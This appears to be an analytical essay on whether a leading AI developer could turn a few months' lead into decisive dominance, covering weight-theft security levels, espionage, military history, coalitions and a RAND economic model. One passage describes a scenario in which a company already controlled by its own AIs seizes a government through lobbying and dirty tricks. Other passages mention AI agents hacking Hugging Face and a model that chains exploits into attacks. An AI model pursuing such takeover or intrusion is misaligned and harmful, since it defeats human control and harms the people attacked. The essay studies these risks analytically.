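In AI 2027, China steals model weights only once. OpenBrain then limits how quickly data can leave its data centres, so a similar theft would take more than three months. A follower two months behind and moving at the leader's pace would build a comparable model before the copying finished. A follower moving at half that pace would need four months, so it would also gain nothing from the theft if setting up the stolen model took another month. In a fast takeoff, security can therefore protect a lead just by slowing theft.

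### Security levels and where laboratories stand

In a 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that a laboratory at that level could probably stop. The table adds the typical budgets that Dean lists.

| Level | Attackers the laboratory could probably stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 |
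| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states in their routine operations | up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | up to $1 billion |

In April 2025, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, mainly because he assumed that about 1,000 employees could work with the weights. A laboratory at level 2 cannot reliably stop a well-organised criminal group, let alone a state. Dean thought Google might be at level 3. He expected the leading American company to reach level 3 by the end of 2026 and level 5 by December 2027.

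These are an outsider's estimates, but other evidence also suggests that security has been weak. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which even RAND's level 2 standard rules out.

In their 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the levels to algorithmic secrets. They think many developers may already meet the first two levels, and that a company could probably reach the third without becoming a fundamentally different company. Levels 4 and 5 would require measures such as restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and possibly government help. The report does not rate individual companies, so it cannot be used to confirm whether they have moved beyond Dean's estimates. Anthropic moved product engineers to security and related work in 2026, which is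 evidence of effort but does not establish what level it has reached.

Dean estimates that getting from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year, even as a top government priority. The baseline takeoff lasts only 10.3 months, so a leader at level 3 that waited until it had a superhuman coder to start would reach level 5 after the takeoff had ended.

He also reports a poll from an AI security workshop in November 2024. Of the 27 people who answered, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. Fifteen doubted that a government could bring a whole frontier project to level 5 within six months, even with more than $100 billion. Attendees may be unusually worried about theft, but they also know more than most people about how hard it is to prevent.

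### Does espionage keep pace with research?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even if research became ten to a hundred times as fast, leaks and successful spying would increase only a little, because the same kinds of people and institutions would be involved. One of his examples was the Soviet Union, which had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. He was not very confident in his argument, and noted that AI might make spying easier or harder.

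Soviet atomic spying is more relevant to the theft of AI secrets than to the theft of weights. Soviet scientists had to turn what spies told them into a working bomb, which took factories and years of work. A country that steals weights has a finished model and needs only the chips to run it.

AI could also make the theft faster. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so AI can already carry out at least some attacks. Dean measures an AI's hacking ability by how long a top team of five people would take on tasks the AI succeeds at half the time. In his forecast, DeepCent's AI goes from 2 hours in December 2026 to 4,000 hours a year later. But he extrapolated the later figures from the trend in research multipliers. He therefore assumed that hacking keeps pace with research, and the figures are not evidence that it does.

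The leader can also use AI for defence, and its AI is better than its rival's. In the same forecast, OpenBrain's AI goes from 5 hours to 200,000, so its advantage over DeepCent's grows from 2.5-fold to 50-fold. Anthropic gives a real example of AI's use in both attack and defence. Its model Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to the model, the developers of the web browser Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

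Secure software does not stop employees from leaking secrets. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures a serious threat from every type of attacker. Automation might reduce this threat because fewer people would need to know the secrets. Dean expects that number to fall from 2,000 at OpenBrain in December 2026 to 100 a year later, and the number of spies or coerced employees among them to fall from 20 to none. However, the last few spies or coerced employees may be hard to find. In a poll of ten people, the average estimate was a 51% chance that an American government project with 200 carefully chosen researchers would still include at least one such person.

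Kokotajlo's claim is more convincing about how often thefts succeed than about how much they matter. Recruiting an insider may take as long as ever, and secrets that leak at a constant rate become a shrinking share of what the leader discovers. But a single theft of weights transfers more progress when research has been faster. If the half-pace follower stole the superintelligent AI researcher in month 8.3, it would gain more than 21 human-only years of progress at once. A ten-month takeoff may leave time for only one such theft, but a state could try repeatedly if the takeoff lasted several years.

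## When a gap becomes decisive

At the end of the baseline takeoff, the leader is 106 human-only years ahead in AI software research, but not in submarines, missiles or factories. The leader still has to use its better AI for something other than AI software research, and it has three months to do so before the follower has an equally good AI, unless it can hold the follower back.

The more AI speeds up research in another field, the more a lead of a few months matters there. At a hundred times the human pace, weapons research would make 25 years of progress in three months. Even then, the leader would be ahead only in knowledge, because it would still have to build the weapons and train people to use them.

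### The argument from military history

A 2019 comparison by Kokotajlo suggests how large an advantage would be enough to be decisive. He expressed it in Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player 400 points above an opponent should win about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least that much of an edge over the entire world of 30 years earlier. One of his examples was Germany in 1939 against the world of about 1910.

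*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* extends this to AI by explicitly conjecturing that when technology advances faster, the lead a country needs for dominance shrinks in proportion. The 30-year lead needed at the pace of the industrial era would shrink to three years at ten times that pace. For a three-month lead to be enough, military technology would have to advance 120 times as fast as it did in the industrial era.

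Commenters criticized the historical half of the argument. One pointed out that the Germany of 1939, if moved to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the oil and steel industries of the time could not have supplied its army. Kokotajlo replied that it could have conquered western Europe first and used the industry it found there. The same commenter mentioned Afghanistan, where the United States suffered a political defeat even though its opponents' weapons mostly dated from before 1989. Kokotajlo accepted the example but was not sure what it implied for AI.

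Another commenter noted that being 30 years ahead in one company is different from being 30 years ahead as a country. An aircraft maker sent back in time would lack the materials and parts that other firms supply. This objection applies well here, since the leader's 106 years are all in one kind of software.

### Ideas or time

A reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on a lead in ideas instead of a lead in time. Kokotajlo thought a better model would probably work that way. He wanted data showing that the lead in years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year, but he had none.

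If dominance takes a fixed gap in ideas, measuring the lead in years or in ideas gives the same answer. Suppose a project starts three years ahead, then everything speeds up tenfold while 90% of progress stays public. By the earlier formula, its lead shrinks to 0.38 years, but under the conjecture it needs three. Measured in ideas, its lead grows from 3 to 3.8 years of progress at the old pace, but it needs 30. Either way, the project has about an eighth of the lead it needs. It would have exactly enough if all progress were private.

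If part of what makes a lead decisive takes a fixed amount of calendar time, the necessary lead shrinks less than the conjecture implies. For example, faster research doesn't let armies train recruits ten times as fast. A short lead then gives less of an advantage than the progress gap suggests.

After correcting his clock-time error, Kokotajlo was unsure what to believe, because he still thought history showed that rapid takeovers have happened many times and that power has become more concentrated. He also came to think less about decisive advantages and more about points of no return, which AI might cause before anyone could take over the world by force.

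### Companies, states and trade

Christiano's objection that a secretive project loses the gains from trade applies to goods as well as ideas. A project also needs chips, energy and machines, so it would have to trade even if every discovery in the world were public. Kokotajlo conceded that the problem gets worse in a boom. Investors who can afford to fund a secretive project one year may, a few years later, be poor compared with people who backed projects that sell their technology. He suggested that a government could avoid this by taxing the booming economy and spending the money on its own secret project.

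The objection is much weaker for a ten-month takeoff than for one lasting several years. A company with a year's funding in the bank can afford to earn less for ten months.

Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as growth accelerated. But he doubted that a company could do it. Any project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, so it would be closer to a coalition of states than to a company.

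One commenter noted that a project spending a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. It would have to double in size about 17 times to match the rest of the world, while a country with an eighth of world output would need only three doublings.

Kokotajlo answered in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a company doesn't need to fight a government, because small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company, usually one already taken over by its own AIs, gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps dirty tricks. In 2019 he had given the example of Hernán Cortés, who ruled Mexico three years after landing there with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income.

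If he is right, who could take over depends mainly on how much better the leader's AI is at persuasion, hacking and strategy, and little on income or weapons. These skills need few new factories. But the size of the lead needed is also harder to estimate, because nobody has measured what such skills could achieve against a government that has weaker AIs of its own.

### Factories, experiments and holdouts

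In a 2025 LessWrong exchange about Forethought's article on outgrowing the world, Kokotajlo returned to his historical argument, writing that if everything is moving a hundred times as fast, a six-month lead is like being 50 years ahead in military technology. He thought that even a country as small as Israel could then outgrow the rest of the world, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. He withdrew one version of the example, in which Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, because the United States would catch up too quickly.

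Davidson agreed that six months could be an enormous advantage in a takeoff like that of AI 2027. He estimated it might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But once software progress ran out, the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building the new factories and robots then took many years, the follower could use those years to catch up.

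They agreed that, before then, the leader would have to own more than half of the world's physical capital, with each factory or machine weighted by its usefulness for further growth. The next table shows how quickly the leader's capital would have to double to pass that threshold within the calendar lead. The figures are illustrative and assume that the rest of the world's capital does not grow in the meantime.

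| Leader's initial share of capital | Doublings needed | Doubling time with a 3-month lead | With a 6-month lead | With a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 5% | 4.2 | 0.7 months | 1.4 months | 2.8 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.5 months | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |

The first row roughly fits the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. For comparison, Forethought notes that economies have recently taken about 30 years to double. Davidson was unsure whether physical capital could double in under three months so soon after a software takeoff, but thought this more plausible if robotics has had longer to improve beforehand.

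Present construction times are far longer. According to figures Sytsma collected for his RAND study, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 15 months to 5.5 years. A leader three months ahead would have to build a chip factory in a tenth of the shortest time listed to finish it before the follower had the same AI. New products also take time to spread. Smartphones took four years to go from 10% of users to 50%.

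Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AIs to find ways around such delays. They could start by converting existing factories. He gives a chance of between 5% and 50% that within three months they could design and build something like nanobots, microscopic machines that assemble other things. The AIs would work out the theory first and then run only the most informative experiments, in perhaps thousands of laboratories at once. Running experiments in parallel doesn't save time when each one depends on the result of the last, and how far superintelligent AI could shorten such a sequence is one of the main uncertainties in the argument.

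Companies that own scarce equipment could also slow the leader down. Davidson's example is ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that make advanced chips. ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hack it, or pay its suppliers enough to switch sides. Companies like ASML can bargain harder when the lead is short and they have to wait only three months for a second buyer, rather than two years.

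Much of the new industry might be outside the leader's country. Forethought expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States after human-level AI arrives, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and the German government could tax the proceeds. Kokotajlo compared such plants to the mines and railways that European colonisers built on other people's land, and thought their location would not change who won. Davidson found the comparison chilling but was less sure of the outcome than Kokotajlo.

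### Coalitions

Followers can work together to catch up. In Forethought's analysis, if the other countries trade among themselves, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so the leader could have a coalition as easily as its rivals could.

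Breaking off trade would be expensive, since no country can make everything it needs. Forethought imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy were doubling every few weeks, it would soon make up the loss. Threatening to break off trade might be enough to get it a favourable trade deal.

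Forethought also raises a problem for any winning coalition. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer not to form the coalition. But a single government could stop its own economy from splitting in this way, and a common ideology might hold several countries together.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that if a coalition pooled its AI research, the results would leak to the leader, because secrets are harder to keep across many organisations than within one. He added that the second to tenth strongest states could usually defeat the strongest if they combined, but they rarely combine. If the leader were only a few months ahead, they would also have very little time to agree.

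### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

In RAND's February 2026 study, Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself and widens faster than the follower can feasibly respond. The term refers to resources, and Sytsma takes no position on whether the advantage would bring military or political dominance.

His model tracks four gaps between two economies, all on a logarithmic scale, so a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

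- The technology gap, x, is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI.
- The deployment gap, z, reflects how much AI labour each economy uses.
- The hardware gap, h, covers chips, data centres and the energy to run them.
- The capital gap, κ, covers other productive assets, per worker.

Together they determine the income gap:

y = 0.3κ + 0.7(x + z).

This formula relies on the strong assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. Under that assumption, an economy can keep adding AI workers without ever running short of people. Each unit of AI labour is worth between 1 and 16 humans. The upper figure is for an AI that works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, about four times as long, and is up to four times as efficient.

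In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption. As long as human labour remains important, extra AI adds less and less, which weakens every feedback that runs through deployment. This weakening disappears once AI does most of the work, so a decisive advantage is still possible but might take longer to develop.

Three equations describe how the gaps change:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

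dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after a set time. Each λ is the rate at which a gap changes on its own. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying or investing, and a λ of −0.14 halves a gap in about five years. The other terms link the gaps. Using AI widely generates experience that improves it (β), better AI leads to wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The term τ limits deployment when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware allows.

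The model has four cases, depending on whether hardware limits the use of AI and how quickly investment in other capital responds.

| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts quickly** | The gap widens if better AI and wider use reinforce each other strongly enough | The gap widens if income buys new hardware quickly enough |
| **Capital adjusts slowly** | The same condition applies, but the income gap takes longer to open | Technology, hardware and capital all interact, and the condition has no simple form |

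With enough hardware, the gaps close after the head start only if

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ.

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are equal and would each shrink by 20% a year on their own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap also gains 10% of the other, so both shrink by 10% a year. If β and ρ are both 0.9, as in one of Sytsma's examples, the gaps grow by 70% a year. He calls this a development flywheel, and it doesn't require AI that improves itself.

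A hardware shortage can turn a widening gap into a closing one. In another of his examples, the three λ are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With enough hardware, the gap would widen, because 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 is less than 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. When hardware is short and capital adjusts quickly, the condition for closing becomes

λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ,

and here 0.015 is more than 0.01. The gap closes, but so slowly that it takes about 32 years to halve. With a higher μ, the leader's income would pay for enough new hardware to reverse this, and the shortage would protect the leader instead of the follower.

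### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each with randomly chosen parameters. He divided the runs among four lengths of head start and the two speeds of capital adjustment. The head start is the period in which the leader gains ground for reasons outside the model, such as better organisation, rather than a calendar lead. At a typical rate, a year of these gains puts the leader's technology about 65% ahead.

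The table gives the results at year 20, with fast capital adjustment before the slash and slow adjustment after it.

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 33.8% / 37.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 27.0% / 33.0% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 22.8% / 34.4% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
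| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 16.4% / 21.4% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

A hundredfold income gap would be decisive in economic terms. If the leader put a tenth of its income into hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income on hardware each year. In the middle column's runs, the leader's income after 20 years is on average only about 1.3 times the follower's, but Sytsma also counts these as decisive advantages because the gap is still widening.

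A longer head start makes the final gap larger but hardly affects whether the gap closes, because in the equations the feedbacks determine whether it grows or shrinks.

Overall, the gap widened in 79% of the runs, but that is poor evidence of how likely it is to widen in reality, because the result depends heavily on the range of λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the draws were positive. A positive λx means that a technology gap widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. With his ranges for the other parameters, a positive λx always makes the system diverge.

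About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a hundredfold income gap. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, only 82 (between 5% and 6%) did. In 80 of those 82, the leader reached the gap by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the other two through the flywheel alone. Economic feedback can therefore produce extreme dominance without an intelligence explosion, but in this model it rarely does so within 20 years.

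The upper limit of 0.5 for λx comes from Forethought's work on software progress. Sytsma starts with a doubling every six months, or about 1.4 log points a year, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader alone. He counts half of software progress as relevant to the economy and assumes that a quarter of the speedup survives copying:

0.5 × 0.25 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53.

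However, this estimate is in log points added to the gap each year, while λx in the model is a proportional rate. The two are equal only when the technology gap is one log point, or about 2.7-fold. At larger gaps, the model's gap grows faster than the estimate implies. With λx at 0.5 and no other feedback, the logarithm of the technology ratio doubles every 1.4 years, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold.

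In the equations, this also continues for 20 years with no ceiling on software progress. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would settle at a finite size, though perhaps a very large one.

Even with such assumptions, dominance takes much longer than the race between laboratories. Sytsma's summary of the study gives a median of about ten years to reach a hundredfold income gap with an intelligence explosion, though the fastest runs take three. Without an explosion, the median is about 14.5 years. A follower three months behind in the baseline would have its own superintelligence for most of that time.

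### What followers could still do

Sytsma also tested two responses by the follower, each starting when the leader's income reaches five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" combines strict controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap, counting only runs that would otherwise have reached one.

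| Response | Strength | Prevented, no intelligence explosion | Prevented, intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| | Medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| | Strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| | Medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| | Strong | 19.3% | 0.8% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one.

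The low figures for intelligence explosions partly reflect how Sytsma represented the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the positive values of λx go up to 0.5. Only about 12% of that range lies below 0.06, so in most runs the technology gap keeps widening by itself whatever the follower does. A policy that slowed the leader's research more severely would work better. The model does not show whether any such policy exists, short of sabotage or war.

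Acting early helps most in these explosive runs. Strong denial succeeds about 25% of the time if it starts early, compared with 11.5% if it starts at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes more generally that early, weak measures work better than late, strong ones. His results support this less clearly for runs without an intelligence explosion, where strong denial works almost equally well at all the early starting points and weak denial often fails.

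In Sytsma's two-economy model, the follower's responses cost it nothing and always take effect. In practice, a country with a fifth of the leader's income could deny the leader chips only if it or its allies controlled something the leader could not replace, such as ASML's machines. The model has no third parties or alliances, even though a weak follower would need allies the most.

The follower would also need a better warning sign than national income. The leader's income is unlikely to reach five times the follower's during the ten-month baseline takeoff, so a follower that waited for such a gap before responding would already be facing a superintelligence.
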